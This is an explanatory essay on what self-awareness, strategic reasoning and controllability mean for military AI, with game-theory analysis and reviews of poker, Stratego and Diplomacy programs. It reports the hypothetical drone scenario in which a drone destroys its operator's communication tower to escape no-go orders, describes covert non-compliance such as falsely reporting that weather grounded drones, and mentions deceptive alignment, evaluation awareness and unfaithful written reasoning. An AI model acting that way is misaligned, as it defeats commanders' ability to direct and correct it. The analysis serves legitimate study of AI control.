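# Self-awareness, strategic reasoning and the control of military AI

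## What do self-awareness, strategic reasoning and control mean for a machine?

Military artificial intelligence covers software that sorts intelligence, plans operations, and steers or aims weapons, with varying amounts of human approval. Some of it already works without contact with its operators. *How AI with ‘nurtured consciousness’ could transform warfare* (James and Brahimi, 2025) describes a Ukrainian raid of June 2025 in which quadcopters switched to AI-assisted navigation after Russian jamming had cut their GPS and communication links, then struck several airfields. Such a machine faces an enemy who is also thinking, and it has to stay within its orders when its operators cannot repeat them. Writers on either requirement tend to bring in self-awareness, sometimes as a capacity a machine strategist would need and sometimes as a reason it would disobey.

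A commander choosing between two planning systems, one with some knowledge of itself and one with none, needs to know which is safer to use. The system with self-knowledge might catch its own mistakes, but it might also be able to evade correction. The commander may not have a choice if a system must be able to reason about itself to reason about an adversary. The answer depends on what "self-awareness" means, and people use the term for at least five different things.

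### Five meanings of self-awareness

A system that plans drone missions, for example, has to pick aircraft, routes and timing when an officer orders a strike on a bridge.

A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own properties, policy (the rule by which it picks actions) or likely behaviour. The bridge planner has one if, for example, it stores the facts that its drones can fly for ninety minutes and that its own routing software always routes them west when a radar switches on, and then uses those facts in planning. The simplest version is fault detection. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, counts a machine as minimally self-aware if it monitors and responds to its own physical states, for instance by detecting a difference between its expected and actual state. A drone that registers a damaged rotor and turns home would qualify,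 as would many ordinary machines.

Metacognition is the assessment of one's own knowledge, errors and abilities. The planner would show it by, for example, estimating a 60% chance that it has identified the right bridge and passing the case to a human because that chance is too low. The estimate is useful only if about six in ten identifications made with that confidence are correct. The planner can do all this without representing what kind of thing it is.

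Suppose the officer asks the planner why the drones are going in from the south. The planner could read its own log and infer a plausible reason, as an outside analyst could. It introspects only if its answer comes from access to the internal state that determined the choice. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The system's report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the system has already produced and can reread. The system must also have registered the state as its own before or while putting it into words. Lindsey concedes that the experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

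AI researchers say a model has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI system and whether someone is training, testing or using it. (Soldiers use the same phrase for knowing the battlefield.) The planner would show it by working out that the bridge's coordinates lie on a test range and that the order is therefore an exercise. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple check of whether a model knows it is an AI, which is to tell it to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not.

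Phenomenal consciousness means having subjective experiences. The planner's flight-time tables, confidence figures and logs would not settle whether it had any. Lindsey explicitly leaves subjective experience aside, and a commander can mostly do the same, because the planner's behavior is what matters for command. Anyone who thinks experience would change that behavior needs to explain how.

A system can have one of these without the others. The planner with excellent confidence figures may not represent itself as a computer program, while a chatbot can correctly state that it is an AI and still claim knowledge it lacks. Researchers also disagree on the labels. *AwarenessBench* (2026) divides the field into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness, with the last meaning awareness of the environment, excluding other agents. *Know Thyself?* (2025) notes that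 researchers often define self-awareness as a model's ability to recognise that it is a language model, and adds the ability to identify its own writing.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes five ascending levels of situational awareness. At the lowest, a model can identify itself as an AI. At the middle levels it can tell a test from real use, understand how its developers trained it, and reason about how its outputs will affect its own future. At the highest it can predict its own behaviour. This ordering looks doubtful, because the bridge planner that predicts its own detours has part of the highest ability but lacks the lowest. James and Brahimi use "nurtured consciousness" to mean reasoning informed by culture, history and trauma, which is very different from experience in the philosophers' sense. A report that a model "is self-aware" therefore means little until one knows which ability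 the researchers tested.

### Strategic reasoning

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by considering what others will choose, when they are doing the same. Routing drones around a fixed radar is planning, which may be very hard, but it becomes strategic only when the radar can move and its crew is trying to predict the route. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of such abilities in models that handle both images and text, explains that other participants matter because an agent's reward depends on their actions as well as its own.

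In an invented example, an attacker can send drones at a bridge from the north, which is the shorter route, or from the south. The defender has one air-defence battery and must place it before seeing the drones. The table gives the chance that the strike succeeds.

| | Battery in the north | Battery in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Drones from the north | 20% | 80% |
| Drones from the south | 60% | 40% |

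No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the drones come from the north, the defender wants the battery there. The attacker then prefers the south, the defender moves the battery south, and the attacker goes back to the north. The two sides can reach a stable outcome by randomising. Suppose the attacker chooses the north one time in four and the defender puts the battery in the north half the time. The attack then succeeds ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 60 = 50% of the time if the battery is in the north and ¼ × 80 + ¾ × 40 = 50% of the time if it is in the south, so the defender gains nothing by changing. The attacker succeeds ½ × 20 + ½ × 80 = 50% of the time from the north and ½ × 60 + ½ × 40 = 50% of the time from the south, so the attacker gains nothing by changing either.

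This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It does not guarantee anyone a good result, and it is not the best reply to an opponent who plays badly. If the defender always guards the north, the attacker should attack from the south every time, which yields 60%.

Much strategic skill therefore lies in reading the particular opponent. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, measures this skill with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If they all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is about 22. Further steps of reasoning lower it to about 15 and eventually to zero, which is the Nash equilibrium. People typically stop after one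 or two steps, so a player who guesses zero against ordinary people will usually lose.

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes strategic reasoning as the ability to anticipate a counterpart's behaviour and possible future actions. Like the definition in *VS-Bench*, this one concerns the other player. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) also bases strategic reasoning on modelling other agents' beliefs, intentions and capabilities, and it names metacognition as a requirement alongside strategic reasoning. It is disputed whether a player must also reason about itself.

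### Control, reliability and refusal

Controllability is the degree to which authorised people can direct, limit, correct and stop a system. Reliability is how consistently the system does what it was fielded to do, including in untested conditions. The two are easy to confuse because a machine that does the wrong thing looks out of control whatever the cause.

An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes how Marines got past an object-recognition system for detecting human movement at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They did somersaults and hid under cardboard boxes as they approached. The system did what its operators had set it up to do, and nothing in the account suggests that it resisted them, but it was not reliable enough to detect the Marines.

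The reverse case is imaginary, though people often retell it as fact. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, described a drone that training had "reinforced" to go after surface-to-air missile sites. In the scenario, as Asia Times reports it, the operator's "no-go" orders interfered with the mission. The drone had learned not to act against its operator, so it attacked the communications tower that carried the orders and then destroyed the missile site. Hamilton stressed that the scenario was hypothetical, so it is not evidence about any real drone, but it shows how a weapon could be very good at hitting its intended targets and still be nearly impossible to command.

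In the American dispute of 2026 over Anthropic's model Claude, the two sides used "reliable" to mean different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was referring to performance. He wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, according to Reason's *Anthropic CEO Refuses Pentagon Demands To Remove Safeguards on Military AI* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a podcast that he needed "a reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle", SecurityWeek reported. He meant a supplier's willingness to go along, so a system could satisfy him and still fall well short of what Amodei had in mind.

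When an AI planner does not carry out an order, the officer who gave it needs to know whether the cause was refusal, failure or covert non-compliance. Suppose the officer orders a strike on a bridge, and the bridge is still standing an hour later. The planner may have refused, openly declining the order and perhaps reporting that there were civilians on the bridge. It may have failed, sending the drones to the wrong bridge or losing them on the way. Or it may have covertly not complied, for example by reporting that weather had grounded the drones when the weather was fine. The officer learns of a refusal at once and can overrule it, check the claim about civilians or use other means. A failure needs an engineering fix. Covert non-compliance is the worst of the three for control because the officer does not know that there is anything to correct.

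Much of the legal and ethical writing concerns open refusal. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a robot should refuse an order that appears manifestly unlawful. A post on the University of Oxford's politics blog raises the concern that machines able to refuse unjust orders may also refuse just ones.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a model is refusing a task or failing at it. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to decline exercises about their own internal states, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better at them. A tester with only the ordinary version might have attributed its poor results to a lack of ability, when they were partly due to a trained habit of declining.

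### Language models and their statements about themselves

Most of the recent debate concerns large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. Developers adjust these numbers using an enormous quantity of text until the network is good at predicting what comes next. This stage, called pretraining, produces a system that can continue almost any document, including harmful ones.

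In post-training, which comes next, developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want or reward the answers they prefer. This changes the model's numbers again, so that it takes on some requests and declines others. Anthropic sets out its intended principles for Claude in a document it calls a constitution, while other companies use other methods to build in guardrails. Lindsey's variants show the separate roles of pretraining and post-training, since they share a pretrained base with the ordinary Claude models but differ in post-training. Developers can evidently make a model more or less ready to refuse without building a new one from scratch.

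A model's statements about itself come from this same process, so they are weak evidence of what happens inside it. The training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can produce fluent descriptions of thoughts whether or not anything in the network corresponds to them. The AI critic Gary Marcus points out that language models have claimed to have children. He was answering Michael, whose television remarks about Claude's "soul" appear in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. A model can also describe itself correctly without inspecting its own architecture. It may call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training included that sentence.

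The reasoning that many models write out before answering has the same weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which models described their own personalities in stable, human-like ways that did not match their behaviour. A model can seem to report on itself better than other models can, but *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) points to a test of judgments about language in which similarity between models largely accounted for this advantage.

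A model's reports about its own internal state are weak evidence, but they are still some evidence. Experiments that alter that state and check whether the model's report changes have found that its access to the state is limited and unreliable. An AI planner's assurance that it will obey, or that it is certain about the bridge, should count for little compared with a record of what it has done.

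### Two claims about self-awareness

One claim in this debate is that strategic reasoning needs self-awareness. Kim, for example, calls recursive self-modelling (reasoning about one's own reasoning) "foundational to metacognition, theory of mind, and strategic interaction". The claim is appealing because an attacker who wants to predict the defender has to ask what the defender expects the attacker to do, which looks like a question about oneself. But it does not follow that the attacker needs all five kinds of self-awareness, or any particular one. If some system plays well against thinking opponents without a given kind, then strategic reasoning does not need that kind.

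James and Brahimi argue that even the most advanced systems risk misreading adversaries without "nurtured consciousness". Their argument is about knowing the adversary's history and culture, so it doesn't support the idea that a strategist must know itself, although it sounds like a stronger version of that idea. One of the two is a founding partner of a firm that invests in military AI companies.

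Others fear that self-awareness brings the power to refuse. In a research version of this fear, *The Reasoning Trap* places the critical danger at the levels where a model reasons about its own future and predicts its own behaviour, because awareness at those levels could enable deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so as to keep other aims. This concern is about covert non-compliance rather than open refusal, which would reveal that the model was not complying.

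The popular form of the claim also combines two propositions, one of which could be true without the other. The first is that a machine with self-awareness will be able to refuse, and the second is that a machine without it will not. A commander who accepts the second will assume that a system with no self-knowledge cannot disobey.

If strategic reasoning requires self-awareness, and self-awareness enables a machine to refuse orders, then any machine able to outthink an enemy could also refuse its commander's orders. The commander would have to accept that risk or do without the machine. If strategic reasoning does not require self-awareness, the commander can have a strategist that lacks it. But if a machine can also refuse orders without self-awareness, leaving self-awareness out will not make it obedient, and may deprive the commander of a system that can tell when it has targeted the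 wrong bridge.

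## Does game theory require a player to model itself?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. For a given game, one can list everything a player must know to choose well, then check whether the list includes facts about the player itself. Some games require no such facts, while others require the player to represent its own policy as an opponent might infer it. Only a few results in game theory require more than that.

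### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The guessing game described earlier, in which players aim for two-thirds of the average guess, looks like good evidence that strategists need self-awareness. Random guesses average 50, so a player who reasons n steps ahead guesses 50 × (⅔)ⁿ, which gives 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and so on towards zero. Zero is the only Nash equilibrium, because if everyone picks the same positive number, anyone can do better by going lower.

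A player who guesses 33.3 has a crude model of other people but no view about what they think. A player who guesses 22.2 believes the others have reasoned about the crowd, which includes that player, so Kim describes this level as "modeling opponents modeling you". But the player also believes these opponents are wrong, because they assume everyone else guesses at random. The player needs an idea of how others see players like itself, but that idea doesn't have to match what the player is actually like. A two-line program that multiplies 50 by two-thirds twice would also guess 22.2, without modeling anyone. The levels describe a justification for a guess, which may not be how the player arrived at it.

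The player does enter the calculation in one way, because its own guess is part of the average. If the other fifteen people in a group of sixteen average 50, the best guess is 32.6, slightly below 33.3, which is two-thirds of 50. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) saw no indication that her subjects tried to make this correction.

Each session of her experiment put 15 to 18 people in a classroom for four rounds, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) per round. Sixty-seven people played in the sessions that used two-thirds. Their first guesses averaged 36.7, so the winning number was about 25. Nobody chose zero. Almost half the guesses fell near 33.3 or 22.2, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. Two steps was about the right depth, since a player who reasoned further would have guessed too low.

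By the fourth round the median guess had dropped to between 3 and 10, depending on the session. Nagel found that people had not learned to reason more deeply. The most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. A simple learning rule fit the data better: people who had cut too little from the last average cut more the next time, and people who had cut too much cut less. On average, 73% of the adjustments in a session went in the direction the rule predicts. The groups moved most of the way to equilibrium while remembering little more than their last guess and how it had turned out.

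### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player shows heads with probability p, it wins with probability p when the second player shows heads and 1 − p when the second player shows tails. The smaller of these two probabilities is highest when p is ½, and the first player then wins half the time whatever the second does. The same is true for the second player, and the game's only equilibrium is for both players to flip fair coins.

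This calculation uses only the payoffs, so the player doesn't need to consider the opponent's beliefs or its own habits and abilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. The attacker in the bridge example uses such a strategy by flying north one time in four, and the best two-player poker programs use approximations of one. In many tactical contests, one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. This usually isn't true of wars as a whole, because both sides can lose from escalation.

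As in the bridge example, a player that wants the guarantee has to give up exploiting weak opponents. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give the example of a first player that repeats heads, heads, tails against an opponent who always shows heads. It wins two rounds in three, where a coin-flipper would win half. But an opponent who spotted the pattern could win every round. A player that gives up the coin flip to exploit an opponent therefore needs to estimate how predictable it has become. That estimate is a limited self-model, which only has to contain the player's pattern of play as the opponent could reconstruct it from past rounds.

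The guarantee also fails once the players have interests in common. Two friendly drones meeting head-on are safe if both turn left or both turn right. Both arrangements are equilibria, and a drone can't choose between them from the payoffs alone. It has to know what the other drone expects it to do.

### When each player predicts the other

Suppose each player's strategy is a computer program and everyone can read both programs. If each program chooses its move by simulating the other and picking the best reply, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever produces a move. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup holds the poison by reasoning about what Westley will think Vizzini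 thinks. Game theorists have traditionally avoided this regress by assuming that players choose a Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't explain why anyone would learn to play one.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which players learn to play a Nash equilibrium. Two players repeat a game forever. Each starts with probabilities for the strategies the other might be using, updates them as play goes on, and makes the best reply to those beliefs. If each initially gave some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using, their predictions eventually become accurate and their play settles into a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer call that small probability a grain of truth.

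The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the opponent is also making best replies to its own beliefs. A player's list of possible opponents must therefore include strategies as sophisticated as its own. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Say that they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the repeated version, suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some date or until the first defection, and to defect from then on. The best reply to those beliefs is a strategy of the same type, so the list contains a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues note that if the list also includes tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the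 other player's last move, the best reply is no longer on it.

For richer lists, the early results were mostly impossibility proofs. Wyeth and colleagues describe one by Foster and Young that uses matching pennies with tiny random changes to the payoffs. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails look exactly equally good. This almost never happens after the changes, so the players stop randomising. Then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them is missing an easy chance to win.

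Leike and colleagues get around such results with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that a program can query about what any program will do, including itself. A query names a program, an input and a probability p, and the oracle reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The difficult case is a program that queries whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs whichever the oracle reports as less likely. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers. This is the same solution as in matching pennies, with the program playing against a prediction of itself.

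They use the oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every strategy a computer can carry out, together with the best replies to beliefs about that class. Having a grain of truth still doesn't guarantee good play if the players don't know what game they are in. A player may start out convinced that any departure from its habit will bring zero reward forever, and so never test the idea. In one of the paper's examples, two such players keep repeating the heads-heads-tails pattern described above, and the second loses two rounds in three. Players do approach equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting on it for a while and then drawing again. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three 2016 authors, later acknowledged that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution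 to Kalai and Lehrer's own version of the problem, and they supplied one.

The result shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible, but the player's hypotheses must include reasoners as capable as itself. The proof does not require the player to identify any of these reasoners as itself. In the version for unknown games, the players start without even knowing that they have opponents. The result is not a design for a military planner. A computer can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but it cannot tell how close it has got.

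### Programs that read each other's code

Self-reference is much more literal in program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. The players submit programs instead of moves, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates the definition, under which two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

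If both players in a single prisoner's dilemma submit the program "cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to mine, otherwise defect", each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, which it could never be in the ordinary one-shot game. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

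This program has a perfect copy of its own text, but that amounts to little self-knowledge, because the program only checks whether the copy matches its opponent's code character by character. An opponent whose code differed by one blank space would fail the check, even if it behaved identically in every case. The program also doesn't need to be given its own code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that programmers can get the same results with quines, which are programs that reproduce their own source.

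*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a more forgiving program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain, but at each link there is a probability ε that the program cooperates without simulating further. This ends the chain, and every earlier program in it then cooperates too. If ε is 5%, the chain has about twenty links on average. The regress can therefore end without an oracle, and the program needs its own code only to show it to the simulated opponent. With three players, each simulation sets off 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below a half, so the simulations can multiply without end.

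Programs that ignore the opponent's code and always defect are also in equilibrium with each other. Access to source code, including their own, makes better outcomes possible for players, but they don't need it to play the game.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, make the strongest case for self-modelling in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). In the usual theory, an agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions but treats its own policy as outside that world. They argue that this distorts the agent's picture of other agents, because those agents are forming beliefs about it. Their "embedded" agent assigns probabilities to possible universes that include the agent itself, and it predicts its own next action along with its next observation.

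This lets the agent treat its own choice as evidence about another agent's choice, if it thinks the other agent resembles it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against a copy of itself. If r is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, then with the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 3r on average and defecting is worth r + 4(1 − r), or 4 − 3r. Cooperating is better when r is above two-thirds. For an exact copy, r is 1, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

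Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theorists argue that choosing to cooperate does nothing to make the copy cooperate, and that defecting scores one point more whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. They prove that their agents, given a grain of truth, converge towards play in which each agent's policy is close to a best response to its own beliefs, including those about itself and its resemblance to others. They call this a subjective embedded equilibrium.

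Here the player does need more than its policy as others see it. It needs to represent itself as part of the world and estimate how far its choices correlate with other agents' choices. That could matter in practice if two opposing planners ran on the same base model, since the paper lists shared origin as a source of similarity. But the extra self-modelling mainly helps with cooperation and coordination. In matching pennies the players have no joint gain to reach, and flipping a fair coin still can't be beaten.

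An agent can also use self-prediction to plan with less computation, replacing much of the search through its future options with a prediction of what it will probably do later. Wyeth and colleagues discuss an agent called Self-AIXI that learns its own policy as it goes and never plans ahead in the usual way. Earlier work suggests that it ends up acting like an ideal planner, though Wyeth and colleagues note gaps in the argument. If that is right, the self-model saves computation without changing the resulting strategy.

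### Commitment and reputation

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a player can gain by giving up options. Suppose a defender holds an island that a rival might attack. If the rival stays at home, the defender gets 3 and the rival gets 1. If the rival attacks and the defender withdraws, the defender gets 1 and the rival gets 3. If they fight, both get 0. Once attacked, the defender prefers 1 to 0 and withdraws. The rival expects this, so it attacks. But if the defender burns the only bridge off the island before the rival decides, it can no longer withdraw. The rival would then get 0 by attacking and 1 by staying at home, so it stays at home and the defender gets 3.

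To see why burning the bridge would help, the defender has to represent a choice it hasn't yet faced, predict that it would give way, and realise that the rival predicts the same. Building a reputation takes similar reasoning over repeated encounters. A defender who fights the first of two rivals loses 1 compared with withdrawing, but gains 2 if the second rival concludes that the defender will fight again and stays away. To work this out, the defender has to consider what others will infer from its record.

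Somebody has to do this reasoning, but not necessarily the player who carries out the threat. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. The promise removes the gain from undercutting, and because it is contractual, it works whether or not the shop assistant knows about it. Similarly, an officer could set a weapon to return fire automatically and announce this. The weapon would then deter attackers without representing its own future. It would also be harder to control, because the threat is credible only to the extent that nobody, including the weapon's commander, can call it off in time.

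A machine that makes its own threats needs a model of its future choices, but none of these results requires introspection, meaning access to one's own internal states. An opponent predicts a player from its code, record and visible options, and the player can study the same material to learn how it appears to others. Commitment requires slightly more, because to know whether its threat is a bluff, a player must predict what it would do under attack, and its record may not include an attack. Accurate introspection might help with that prediction, but so might running a copy of the player through a simulated attack.

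## What self-knowledge have the best game-playing programs needed?

Game-playing programs can show which kinds of self-awareness a strategist doesn't need, at least in a given game. Three programs from 2019 to 2022 are good test cases because their designers published how the programs work. They play poker, Stratego and Diplomacy, games in which players have to consider what the others know, or how the others expect them to act.

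### Pluribus and the hands it might have held

Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves and using no records of human play. After each practice hand, it went back over one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. If the player had folded where calling would have won $200 more, for example, the program added 200 to a running total for calling in that situation. Brown and Sandholm call this total "regret", and the program gradually shifted towards the actions with the most regret. It produced a rough strategy for the whole game in eight days on a single 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

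During a match, Pluribus improves on the rough strategy by searching ahead from its current situation. A chess program can do this by giving each future position a fixed value, but that method fails when players hide information. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, rock is as good as anything else, so a searching program might always choose rock. The opponent would then switch to paper. Pluribus guards against this by assuming that, wherever its search stops, each player can choose among four ways of continuing. These are the rough strategy and three versions of it, one leaning towards folding, one towards calling and one towards raising.

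Pluribus also has to avoid revealing its hand through its bets. If it bet only with the best hands, its opponents would fold whenever it bet. It therefore calculates how it would act with every hand it could be holding, balances those actions, and only then plays the one for its actual hand. It also tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current point in the game with each hand.

A made-up example shows why it needs both calculations. The pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. The opponent can pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. Suppose the player was equally likely to be dealt a strong or a weak hand, but would have folded three-quarters of its weak hands in an earlier round. Only one in five of its remaining hands is then weak. Even if it bets with every remaining hand, only 20% of its bets are bluffs, and the opponent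 should fold. To work this out, the player has to represent what it would have done with cards it wasn't dealt.

This is the limited kind of self-model that game theory calls for. It contains the player's own policy as an opponent might infer it. Nothing in the design represents what Pluribus is or whether a match is a test. Brown and Sandholm also had five copies of the program play against one human. The copies could not deliberately cooperate against the human because they had no information about who else was at the table.

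In the main experiment, Pluribus played five opponents a day for 12 days, drawn from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Players kept the same aliases throughout, so the professionals could look for habits to exploit, and Pluribus never adjusted its strategy in response. Over 10,000 hands, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25. Over another 10,000 hands, five copies of Pluribus playing against one human at a time won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results are statistically significant, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. These results are the evidence for Pluribus's strength, since its method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players.

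### DeepNash and the pieces it keeps hidden

In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. Each player has about 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements, compared with about a thousand possible pairs of cards in poker, so a program can't go through them all as Pluribus does with possible poker hands. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNash, a program that doesn't search. Its neural network takes in the position and gives each possible move a probability.

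DeepNash learned by playing itself, which can easily lead to strategies that cycle without settling, as with the attacker and defender in the bridge example. Its training method damps this cycle by penalizing each player for departing from a reference policy. If a player chooses an action with probability π and the reference policy chooses it with probability π₀, the player's reward falls by η × log(π/π₀), where η sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent gains the same amount. In matching pennies with η at 0.2, a player that shows heads 90% of the time when the reference is 50% loses about 0.12 each time it shows heads. Play settles at a stable point, which becomes the next reference policy, and the process repeats. In the paper's demonstration, both players start with a reference of 99.9% heads. The first stage ends with one player showing heads 90% of the time and the other 26%, and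 repeating the process moves both towards showing heads half the time.

DeepNash's input includes its own pieces, the last 40 moves and the public information about both sides' pieces. The public information about its own side is a small self-model that lists the ranks each piece could still have, given what the opponent has seen. The game software can compile this list from the moves, so DeepNash doesn't have to introspect to find out what it has revealed.

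This is enough for play that looks like deception. In one match, DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece, to chase an enemy 8 as though the Scout were a 10, the highest rank. The opponent tried to capture it with the Spy, which can defeat a 10, and lost the Spy. In another match, DeepNash assigned zero probability to capturing a 6 with its 9, probably because keeping the 9 hidden was worth more than the capture. Perolat and colleagues call the first move a bluff, but note that they use such words for convenience, to describe how the play might look to a human observer. DeepNash has no explicit model of its opponent's beliefs, and it learned to bluff through self-play that rewarded moves that worked.

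In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against human players on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego. That put it third in both the site's 2022 ranking and its all-time ranking. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs.

DeepNash's network may have learned more about its own policy than its designers gave it, and match results can't rule this out. It estimates its chance of winning, which depends partly on how it will play later. In one game it estimated that chance at around 70% despite having lost stronger pieces, because its opponent knew so little about its remaining pieces. This falls short of metacognition, since the network is evaluating the game rather than the soundness of its own judgement.

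### Cicero and its planned moves

Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for territory on a map. They negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their orders at once, with no obligation to keep their promises.

Self-play alone is not enough for Diplomacy. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues discuss a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions but did poorly against several humans, even in versions without negotiation, because its play didn't fit what potential human allies expected. The remedy was more knowledge of people and involved little self-knowledge. For their own program, Cicero, the Meta team used data from 125,261 human games, about a third of which included conversations. They also penalised Cicero during self-play for straying too far from human behaviour.

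Cicero uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what every other player will do, then picks its own best move. It then looks for a helpful move that its negotiating partner might plausibly make. These two moves form an "intent", which a language model turns into a message. If the plan is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the partner's support, the message might ask for that support. Filters throw out messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor.

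Cicero's self-model is mostly its own next move, expressed as a list of orders. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with that plan, compared with 76% for a language model that had access to neither the plan nor the board. Stating its real plans can help an enemy, which is one reason Cicero filters its messages. Cicero also recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, so a promise that matched the plan when it was sent may no longer match by the end of the turn. Having a plan that exists separately from the message helps supervisors, who can compare the two.

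Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### Language models in unfamiliar games

Pluribus, DeepNash and Cicero can each play only one game, whereas a language model can read the rules of a new one. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used software to generate betting games that models were very unlikely to have seen in training. One game uses eight cards, lets players risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card, and subtracts three points for each King at the end. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 such games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average model, though its lead over the next three is within the margin of error. Meta's Llama 3.3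 came last, at 2.56 chips per game below the average.

The researchers calculated exact equilibria for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Against the equilibrium opponent, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any alternative.

Equilibrium play often involves randomising, but the strongest models nearly always gave the same answer in the same situation. They did well without the balancing that is central to Pluribus. An opponent who exploited this predictability could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models, according to a calculation that holds their other moves at equilibrium. However, each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so no opponent could learn a model's habits. Predictable models could lose many more chips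 in longer matches.

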